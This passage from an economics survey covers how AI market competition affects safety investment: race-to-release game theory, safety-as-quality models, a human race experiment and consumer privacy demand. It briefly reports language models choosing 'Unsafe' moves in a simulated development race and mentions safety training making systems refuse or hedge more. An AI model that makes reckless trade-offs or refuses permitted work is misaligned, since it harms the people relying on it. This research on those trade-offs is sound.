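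Published models limit how far prices could rise in a concentrated market. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, others can keep running copies even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind, and any host with chips can undercut a seller who charges much more than the computing costs. Concentration could therefore do little to raise the price of the quality that open-weight models already offer. It could raise prices much more at the frontier, where o1 had sold for 27 times R1's price until R1 appeared. The protection would also weaken if the Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, perhaps because they too needed to earn back their training costs. Published models would then fall further behind the frontier each year and hold down prices for fewer of the tasks that customers want done.

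## Formal models of the race to release first

Providers announce price cuts but rarely publish how much testing they gave up to release a model sooner. Partly for that reason, economists have mostly used game theory to study how competition affects safety investment. They write down what each firm would earn under every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice.

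Formal models of this race began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team that takes more precautions is less likely to finish first. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) points out that only the winner's precautions matter in this model, because the other teams stop work once one succeeds. Each team also chooses its level of precaution only once, so it cannot respond to its rivals' choices. Later models dropped one or more of these assumptions, and some reached quite different conclusions.

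### Two firms with an uncertain product

The model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is the closest to today's market because it concerns products that firms sell, learn about and can withdraw. A firm starts with a finished product that may be unsafe. It can release the product in the first of two periods, or test it privately in the first and decide in the second whether to release it. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Early release always reveals whether the product is safe, because an unsafe product causes harm in the first period, after which the firm withdraws it.

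A safe product earns the firm a profit and gives customers a surplus, the value they receive beyond the price they pay. An unsafe product causes damage, and the firm is liable for part of it.

Choi and colleagues begin with a firm that has no rival. It weighs its profit against its liability, while society weighs profit plus consumer surplus against the whole damage. The firm's timing matches what is best for society when

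uncompensated harm ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit.

Suppose an unsafe product would do $100 million of damage, and customers gain as much from a safe one as the firm does. The right liability is then $50 million. A firm that had to pay the full $100 million would be too cautious, because it would bear all of the damage but receive only half of the benefit. If it paid only $20 million, it would release too early. Even a monopolist would release too early if its liability were too low, so early release alone does not show that competition is the cause.

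Choi and colleagues then add an identical rival. The two products' risks may be correlated, because providers build their models with similar methods. The model also includes a first-mover advantage, so a firm that releases a safe product in the first period keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives in the second. They isolate the effect of competition by comparing the equilibrium with what the two firms would do if they maximised their joint profit.

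A constructed example, slightly simpler than their model, shows how a race to the bottom can arise. Two providers each have a new image model. Each model is safe with probability 0.9, and both are safe with probability 0.85. Private testing finds every fault, so a firm that waits never releases an unsafe model. Early release earns 5 if the model is safe and costs 60 in liability if it is not, so on average it loses 1.5 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60). In the later period a firm with a safe model earns 10. The exception is when both models are safe and only one firm released early, in which case that firm earns 14 and the other earns 6. A firm's expected total is:

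| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm waits | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Firm releases early | 10.9 | 7.5 |

If both firms wait, each earns 10 with probability 0.9, for an expected payoff of 9. A firm that releases alone loses 1.5 at first, then earns 14 in the 85% of cases where both models are safe and 10 in the 5% where only its own is safe, for an expected total of 10.9. The firm left behind earns 6 if both models are safe and 10 if only its own is, for an expected payoff of 5.6. If both release early, each expects 9 in the later period minus the early loss of 1.5, or 7.5.

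A firm gains 1.9 by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early. Each ends up with 7.5 instead of 9, and the chance that at least one unsafe model reaches the public rises from zero to 15%. Both firms would benefit from keeping a promise to wait, but each would do better by breaking it.

In this example, competition changes the outcome only when the liability is between 45 and 79. Below 45, early release makes money on average, so a firm would choose it even without a rival. Above 79, the expected loss from early release is larger than the expected gain from being first (0.85 × 4 = 3.4), so both firms wait. Zuckerberg is right that liability can stop a race, but here it has to be about 75% higher than the amount that would restrain a firm with no rival.

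In the model itself, two firms that both release early share the market and therefore the liability. This makes early release less costly when the rival does it too. With perfect private tests and an early release that loses money on average, there are three cases:

- If the expected gain from being first exceeds the expected early loss, both firms release early.
- If the gain is less than half of the loss, both wait.
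- In between, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait and releases if it expects the other to release.

Choi and colleagues attribute a race in the middle case to fear of missing out. A believable announcement that a firm will wait could prevent it, because neither firm wants to release alone. Such an announcement would not help in the worked example, where each firm would release if it expected the other to wait.

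### What makes being first valuable

The result depends strongly on the size of the first-mover advantage. If the later profits in the example were 11 and 9 instead of 14 and 6, the expected gain from being first would fall to 0.85 and both firms would wait. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help improve a model, a lab with better internal models can build the next one faster, and an AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. They also cite work suggesting that user data is less of an advantage where rivals can obtain similar data or where learning soon levels off.

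Price records suggest that the advantage of releasing first is modest for text models sold by the token, where customers can switch easily and rivals soon overtake the leader. The advantage is probably larger for personal agents, which keep their users' files, contacts and preferences.

Customers who care about safety could strengthen the race. A firm that released early and caused no harm has a public safety record, while its rival has only private test results. Buyers who trust the record more than the tests reward the first firm for taking the risk of an early release. Choi and colleagues note that part of the first-mover advantage can be understood as a premium for this proven safety.

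Correlated risk also raises the value of being first, because a head start is worth nothing if the rival's product is unsafe, and correlation makes it more likely that both products are safe. The effect is small in the example, where the chance that both models are safe is 85%, compared with 81% if their risks were independent. For products that are as likely to be unsafe as safe, that chance rises from 25% with independent risks to 50% with identical risks.

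### When firms wait for each other

Correlation can also have the opposite effect. If private tests are weak and the two products share the same faults, a rival's release is the best test a firm can get, and it comes at no expense to the firm. Each firm may then wait for the other to go first.

Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, and unsafe with probability 0.6. Private tests catch three quarters of faults. The market is worth 100 per period, liability is also 100, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. By the paper's formulas, a firm that releases alone expects to earn 4, while the firm that waits and watches expects 16. If both wait, each expects about 7, so neither goes first. Their combined expected earnings would be 20 if one did, compared with about 14 if both wait.

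Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. They also show that when the two periods count equally and the damage to society is large enough, society is better off if neither firm releases early, even though the delay costs the firms money.

As the probability of an unsafe product rises, their model can move from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry, and then to a region where risk alone keeps both firms from releasing early. They locate the boundaries between these regions for a case where liability equals one period's profit. With liability that low, delay can be worthwhile only for products that are more likely to be unsafe than safe, so the exact boundaries are of little use for understanding a typical chatbot.

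Choi and colleagues take the quality of testing as given in their model and name investment in safety as a subject for later research. Their results therefore concern only one part of safety investment, the delay in release that a provider accepts.

### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm chooses how to divide its limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

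They also find that the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for a firm once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would also hurt a firm that had stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The effect of resources on safety also reverses at this number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, it may also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can then invest in both speed and safety. This suggests that a price war that drained firms of money could make their products more dangerous in a small industry but less dangerous in a crowded one.

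Polborn's own 2025 paper reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals, finding that two are the most dangerous and that adding more reduces recklessness. Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrain its AI. Looser restraint makes an AI more competitive, but the least restrained AI determines the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. With N equal players, loosening restraint slightly raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N². This factor falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field.

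This result depends on the size of the prize. Each player also has less to lose in a larger field because its chance of winning is smaller. Polborn's equilibrium condition combines the two effects and implies that two rivals are worse than three only if winning is worth less to a player than avoiding the catastrophe. With a larger prize, a third rival makes matters worse.

Polborn had human extinction in mind, so it was natural to assume that the prize is smaller than the loss from disaster. For a company whose worst outcome is bankruptcy, the prize could easily be larger than the loss, and adding rivals would then be dangerous in this model too. Restraint also uses no resources in Polborn's model, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety and speed draw on the same limited resources.

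### When profit-seeking firms slow down unaided

In the worked example, a firm would release early even if it knew its rival would wait. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described his own position differently in January 2026. When an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

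*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, works out when profit alone could lead firms to act that way. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may strike, which would permanently end both firms' profits.

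The result depends on four quantities. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate β with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of full speed. The last quantity is the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. There are three ranges:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a lasting slowdown from a level start.
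- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and slowing to the pace of safety are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, slowing to the pace of safety is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The two cutoffs reflect the cost to a firm of slowing down with its rival and the cost of slowing down alone. A firm that slows to the pace of safety gives up a fraction 1 − g of its growth. If its rival slows too, the firm loses some profit growth but avoids the damage from the rival's progress, so the net cost depends on α − β. If the firm slows alone, it bears the whole cost α.

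One of their numerical cases falls in the middle range, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9. When the firms start level, racing is worth 0.34 times its initial profit to each firm, and slowing together is worth 0.40 times. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival keeps racing, the leader gets slightly less from slowing than from racing, so it races. Neither firm would slow down alone, although both would be better off if they slowed together. Altman's remark that competitive pressure may keep companies from putting safety first fits this range, but it would also fit a worse situation in which each firm hopes the other will slow down and intends to keep racing itself.

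Faster progress in safety and more patient investors both make a slowdown easier to sustain. Secrecy can make it harder, because a firm that can develop a model internally for months before its rival finds out may build a lead that the rival's response cannot undo. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track internal models, which is close to what Amodei proposed in September.

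Their July paper assumes that a firm cannot restart development once it stops, and that it is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. The firms race until disaster strikes if they have little trust in each other, but probably stop if they have enough. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

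The optimistic part of these results assumes that a disaster would end every firm's profits, but many harms from today's products would not. For example, if a model produces sexual images of real women, its provider and rivals can remain profitable. The hazard to their profits is then close to zero, which is in the range where firms race. The prospect of losing all profits, which may deter firms from risking a catastrophe, therefore does not protect these women.

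### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

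The 18 months are one of the model's inputs, which Gan chose so that racing labs would behave as they do in a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the race at full speed | 18 months | Taken from the scenario |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Taken from the scenario |
| Computing power that racing labs spend on research | 50% | Imposed |
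| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed |
| Value of a head start | One year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing labs choose the 50% research share |
| Yield of safety research | Each year cuts later hazard by about 64% | Fitted to the scenario's estimate that regulation would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40% |

None of these values is estimated from the behavior of real labs, and Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 69-month result depends on these inputs and on the model's omission of revenue from customers during the race. Without that revenue, a month's delay reduces the three labs' combined final value by only 0.25%. Because the loss is so small, they would agree to almost stop, using 0.06% of their computing power for research. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would give 30 months and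 a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Gan also tries to separate the effects of the contest and the externality between labs, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality closes only 39%, because the two effects magnify each other. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. If it is below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone would push labs past the assumed research share, so the contest is not needed to explain their speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the chance should be higher in a race this fast, but the importance of competition in the model depends on a disputed assumption about risk.

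The model also counts against Zuckerberg's advice that each lab can slow down without waiting for the others. If one of the three labs adopted the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's restraint because, in their model, a credible commitment to safety leads rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, when speeds are nearly equal, rivals respond by slowing down if the prize is large enough and speeding up if it is smaller.

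Requiring labs to devote more computing power to safety reduces the risk less than one might expect. If the required share rose from 5% to 25%, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan draws the same lesson for the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for safety audits but lets each lab decide how fast to move.

Gan's most surprising result is that open source would end the contest if every lab published all its findings about capabilities immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. A lab's research would advance its rivals' models along with its own, so it could no longer gain time for itself alone while the others carried most of the added risk. Each lab would therefore weigh the hazard as the whole industry does and slow to the pace of the common rule.

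Real releases differ from this ideal because labs keep some research private, publish the rest late and may help foreign rivals. With Gan's fitted value of a head start, a publishing lag of only four months would raise the publishing lab's odds against a rival by about 35%. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the misuse of published AI models. The result supports the idea that openness can weaken a race, but it does not show that open-weight models are safer.

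### Which assumptions decide the answer

| Model | What each firm chooses | Who bears a failure | Effect of rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | When to release | Society, with the firm at fault paying part | Release too early or, with weak tests, too late for joint profit |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Every firm | More firms increase speed and danger |
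| Polborn | How tightly to restrain its AI | Every player | Two rivals are the most dangerous number if the prize is small |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop | Both firms | Racing at low hazard, slowing at high hazard, either in between |
| Gan | How much computing power to spend on research | Every lab | Much faster development than under a common rule |

The reward for being first has the most consistent effect. In Gan's model, halving the value of a head start lengthens the race from 18 months to 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. When buyers switch easily and leads are short, as price records suggest is the case for many text models, providers should feel less pressure to release early than in a race to AGI with a lasting prize. But a provider may still release its current products early if it expects them to decide who wins the AGI race.

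The effect of adding firms is less certain. In Gan's model, labs race harder when a fourth joins if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each lab brings its own fixed hazard, a lab may devote less to research as the field grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. The effect therefore depends on how risk adds up across firms, as well as on the size of the prize and the cost of safety.

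These models show the conditions under which a race to the bottom could arise among firms that only want profit. They cannot show how large the effect is, because that depends on how much market share a provider gains by releasing early, how much liability it expects to pay and how many faults another month of testing would find. Nobody has measured these well, and it takes experiments to learn whether people facing such choices act as the equations predict.

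The models also leave out the mechanism Zuckerberg relies on most, in which a provider wins customers by testing longer than its rival. In models where buyers punish unsafe products, competition can raise safety investment.

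## Formal models of safety as product quality

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models safety investment as a game between one provider and several competing builders, the companies that make products on the provider's AI model. His example is a group of travel agencies that run customer service chatbots on the same language model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency that runs it loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

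### Order of moves

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each builder bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each builder decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The builders choose how much to sell, and prices settle where customers buy all of it.

A builder's cost per unit sold is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the amount of safety training data behind its product. The cost that would remain with unlimited training is a, while b sets the size of the accident costs that training can remove and β sets how quickly it removes them. Suppose a is 0.32, the avoidable accident costs are currently 0.08, and β is 0.5. Quadrupling the data halves the avoidable part, so the unit cost falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Quadrupling it again saves only another 0.02. Tsoy takes this shape from research on how a model's errors decline as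 its training data grows, and Gordon and Loeb used the same formula in 2002 for spending on computer security.

The provider and a builder bargain by taking turns making offers. If they fail to agree, the builder does without the AI model and returns to its old, higher costs, so they are dividing the extra profit that the AI model brings the builder. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription, the provider gets half of this extra profit. Per-token fees leave the provider with a little less, because they raise the cost of each sale and the builder sells less. Under either form of pricing, a safer AI model increases the extra profit, so the provider can charge more.

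### What a builder gains by being safer than its rival

Take two builders whose products have a substitutability of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Prices and costs are fractions of the most that any customer would pay. By Tsoy's formula, a builder with unit cost c and a rival with unit cost r sells

q = (1.5 − 2c + 0.5r) / 3.75

per unit of market size, and its profit before access fees and safety spending is q². If both have a unit cost of 0.4, each sells 0.24 and earns 0.0576.

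If one builder's safety work lowers its cost to 0.36, its profit rises by 0.0107 to about 0.0683, and its rival's profit falls to 0.0551. If both do the same work, each gains only 0.0079. The difference of 0.0028 comes from sales that a builder takes from its rival when it alone improves.

Now suppose the safety work costs 0.009. A builder's profit after paying for it is:

| | Rival does not invest | Rival invests |
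| --- | --- | --- |
| Builder does not invest | 0.0576 | 0.0551 |
| Builder invests | 0.0593 | 0.0565 |

Each builder does better by investing in safety whatever its rival does, so both invest, and both end up with less than they started with. The dilemma is the same as in the race to release first, except that here it leads to safer products.

The builders overspend only in terms of their joint profit. Their price falls from 0.64 to 0.616, and their customers gain 0.0119 in total, several times the 0.0021 that the two builders lose. Two builders in this model always invest too little to maximize the sum of profits and customers' benefits. At a substitutability of 0.5, builders invest too much by that measure only once there are eight of them.

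Whether competition raises safety investment here depends on what it is compared with. Under the same demand equations, a company that owned both builders and set their output jointly would gain at most 0.0085 from improving one product, so it would not spend 0.009 to do so. A builder that had never faced a rival product would gain 0.0124, more than either competitor does, because it would sell more units and save money on each. A merger would therefore reduce safety investment in this market, but the arrival of the second builder also reduced it. Further entry reduces it more. A builder in a market of eight gains about half as much from a small cut in unit costs as a builder in a market of two.

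### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's safety training benefits every builder, but the provider receives only part of that benefit. Suppose better training would cost it $6 million and raise the profits of ten builders by $1 million each. With half the bargaining power, the provider could raise its fees by only $5 million in total, so it would not do the training, even though the industry would gain $4 million overall. Together, the builders would be willing to pay the remaining $1 million, but each bargains alone, after the provider has spent the money, so no builder has to cover the training cost to get a deal.

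In many cases the builders make up the provider's shortfall with their own training. The final products are then as safe as if the provider had done more, but each builder repeats work that the provider could have done once. The shortfall can make products less safe when the provider serves so many builders that none adds its own training. Even then, a provider may invest more than is best for the industry's profits if it has strong bargaining power and its customers compete fiercely.

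The competition discussed so far is among builders. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers, where fees fall because builders can threaten to switch. Tsoy argues that competition among providers leaves safety investment unchanged, because each provider still receives the same share of any extra value it creates.

That conclusion holds only if switching providers is difficult. Otherwise, as Tsoy notes, providers would undercut each other until they earned nothing from serving customers, and they would leave the market. Text models sold by the token are often easy to switch between, so they may not meet this condition. The sketch also doesn't seem to account for rival providers dividing the customers between them. In the main model, the return on a provider's training grows with the number of builders that use it, so a provider that lost half its customers would have less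 reason to invest.

Open-weight models create a similar problem. They let builders refuse high fees, but a builder that switches to one has to do all further safety training itself. Tsoy finds that this generally makes the builder's product less safe.

He also considers what happens when the provider is liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the builders' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and nobody's safety investment changes. Liability for harm that nobody previously paid for makes prevention more valuable, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the sales over which safety spending pays off. Safety investment rises if training can prevent most of the harm and may fall if it cannot.

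### Minimum standards

A regulator in Tsoy's model can require a minimum level of safety from the builders or from the provider. A standard for builders has no effect if they already meet it. A stricter one makes them train more, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A standard for the provider may lead builders to cut their own training, but never by enough to make the final product less safe. A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's profits, because it makes up some of the provider's shortfall in safety investment. If a standard is too strict, builders may stop using the AI model or the provider may leave the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

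Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard can make products less safe. Their model has one developer and one builder, who share the revenue from a product that sells better the safer it is. The developer brings the AI model to some level of safety and the builder then raises it further. Each one's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety and the two split it equally:

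| Standard | Level the developer reaches | Final level | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Builder must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and builder 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, the builder adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and revenue would halve, so the developer also invests in safety. A standard of 0.49 for the builder removes this incentive. If the developer does no safety work, the builder must raise the product to 0.49 by itself, and the developer still collects half the revenue. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so the product could become up to a quarter less safe than without one. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the two companies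 renegotiate the split under the standard, the final level is again 0.49, and the builder's profit falls to zero.

Tsoy's model has no such effect because his builders aim for a particular final level of safety. If the provider does less, they make up the whole difference, with or without a standard. In practice, their ability to do this depends on their access to the AI model. Builders can add filters and instructions to a closed model but may be unable to retrain it, which makes it harder to compensate for a careless provider than Tsoy assumes.

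In the last row of the table, where standards apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. The standards commit both companies to this outcome. A simple promise would not, because once the developer had done its part, the builder would earn more by stopping short of 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

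### Reputation and new entrants

In Tsoy's model, safety training never makes an AI system less useful. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Safety versus performance*, assume that it does, for example because a more cautious system refuses or hedges more often. In their model, an established company and a newcomer each decide how much of their training data to devote to performance and how much to safety. A company damages its reputation if its safety violations exceed a limit. This limit is stricter for the established company, since regulators often watch the largest developers most closely and a product with many users has more people to discover its faults.

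The newcomer can therefore devote more of its data to performance and match the established company with a smaller dataset. It can do so even if the established company has unlimited data. With a value estimated from real language models, the calculation has three stages:

- While the established company's dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much data.
- In a middle range, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement only 8-fold.
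- Beyond that range, the requirement stops growing.

This advantage depends on the difference in scrutiny. As the two limits move closer together, the established company's handicap shrinks and the newcomer needs much more data. Halving the gap between the performance levels the two companies could reach with unlimited data multiplies the amount of data the newcomer needs by about 8 at first, and by about 15 once the gap is small.

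Reputation thus makes the established company safer but also helps a less safe rival enter. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the result as "a race to the bottom for safety". They assume that users choose whichever model performs best, and they do not model whether the newcomer survives in the long run. A newcomer that attracted many users would presumably face the same scrutiny as the established company. The problem would last only if new companies kept entering, or if users never learned much about the safety of smaller providers.

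### When buyers' choices favor safety

Tsoy limits his model to everyday errors that become less frequent with training and leaves out catastrophic risks. He also assumes that a builder loses money when its product causes an accident. These assumptions imply that competition rewards safety when the harm falls on buyers who can see it and trace it to the seller.

The first condition matters because a builder counts only the harm that reduces its own profit. Suppose a builder bears a tenth of the harm its product does, β is 0.5, and it does all the safety training itself. By Tsoy's formula, it would use about a fifth as much safety data as a builder that bore all of the harm, and accidents would be roughly twice as common. If it bore none of the harm, it would not pay for any safety training.

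In Tsoy's model, builders also know exactly how much safety training the provider has done when they negotiate the fee. Real builders have to judge from tests and experience, and some can do this much better than others. A travel agency that handles a million chats a month would meet a one-in-a-million fault about once a month, while a private subscriber might never see it. Competition should therefore work better for faults that large business customers can detect than for faults that stay hidden until someone exploits them, such as a security hole that a coding agent leaves in a program.

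Even a visible harm may be hard to trace to its cause. A traveller who receives bad advice knows which agency gave it, but the agency may not know whether the AI model or its own instructions caused the error. If the agency blames itself for the provider's mistakes, it has no reason to pay more for a safer AI model or to switch providers.

When all three conditions hold, a provider that neglects safety should lose customers or have to charge less. It may still release too early if being first is worth more than the accidents would cost. Tsoy's model leaves out this choice because it has no release dates. Travel agencies' chatbots come fairly close to meeting the conditions. Image generators that make sexual pictures of real women fail the first condition, because their buyers would consider the product worse with a stricter filter. Competition for those buyers would reward the provider with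 the weakest safeguards.

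## Experiments and demand data: how competitors and buyers choose

Formal models assume that firms work out their best responses to each other and that buyers can judge what they are buying. Researchers have tested the first assumption in a laboratory game. Evidence on the second comes from choice experiments, surveys and records of app use, which cover consumers much better than they cover businesses.

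### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe one earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

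The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that players would be more cautious at 90%. A player's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play, which also contradicted the researchers' expectations.

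The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a significant difference in a simple comparison but not in a regression that accounts for pairing and players' backgrounds. The groups differed in background, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

The rules of the game may explain why the higher risk had so little effect. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player's expected points over nine rounds are:

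| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to win and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk, so raising that maximum from 60% to 90% reduces the reward for a narrow lead by just 4 points. But the rival can see the move and match it, in which case both players take on some risk and split the same prize.

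After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. They found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which is the difference between a 45% chance and a 66% chance. This result is exploratory and sensitive to the method. In a preregistered form of the regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

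The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression excludes each player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead.

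Every participant had a rival and a large prize for finishing first, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of competition. That would require a comparison group whose members developed alone or each earned a prize for covering a fixed distance. The experiment does provide some evidence about how people respond to each other once they are in a race.

It is hard to generalize from these players to companies. Participants spent about 20 minutes on the experiment for a few pounds, while a provider decides over months with advice from engineers, lawyers and investors. Players also saw each other's every move, whereas a provider rarely knows how thoroughly a rival has tested its model. The prize was about eleven times what two Safe players would earn from nine rounds of play, which resembles a race to AGI more than the market for text models, where leads are short. Because a setback hurt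 only the winner, no player had to decide whether to put outsiders at risk.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Among the models tested with a range of instructions about the executive's appetite for risk, the boldest instruction raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one.

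The models therefore behaved very differently under identical incentives, and even one that matched the human average could respond to its opponent quite differently from the way people did. Models like these are poor substitutes for human players and even poorer substitutes for companies. It is also unclear how well they understood the game. The researchers checked comprehension in only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

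Unlike the human experiment, the study varied the number of competitors. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added. Because the payoffs also changed with the number of players, these results do not establish whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

### What users would pay for

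A choice experiment estimates what a feature is worth to buyers by varying both the feature and the price. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that the average user would pay $11.20 a month to keep people from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount they would pay to keep people from reading their conversations rose to $15.24.

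These amounts are probably too high. The respondents did not have to pay for the plans they picked, and $11.20 is more than twice the price of Google's entry-level subscription. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. When Zou asked for the main reason behind each choice, price was the most common answer, at 38%. Ash, Capozza and Galletta ran a similar experiment with 1,989 people in *Demand for Conversational AI* and also found that privacy affected demand. Interest rose sharply when the price was zero.

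Part of the gap between users' privacy concerns and their actions comes from ignorance. More than 80% of Zou's respondents worried about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on them. Those who knew used more of the available privacy tools, and knowledge predicted behavior better than strength of concern did. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller survey of 300 ChatGPT users, found a similar mismatch, with 82% rating chatbot conversations as at least sensitive but often not acting accordingly.

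These findings concern protection of the user. Zou's plans did not differ in how well the assistant protected other people, for instance by refusing to help a fraudster write to strangers. Users' preferences could work against such protection. A provider that suspects fraud may need an employee to read the account's conversations, and the feature these users valued most was a promise that no employee would ever read them.

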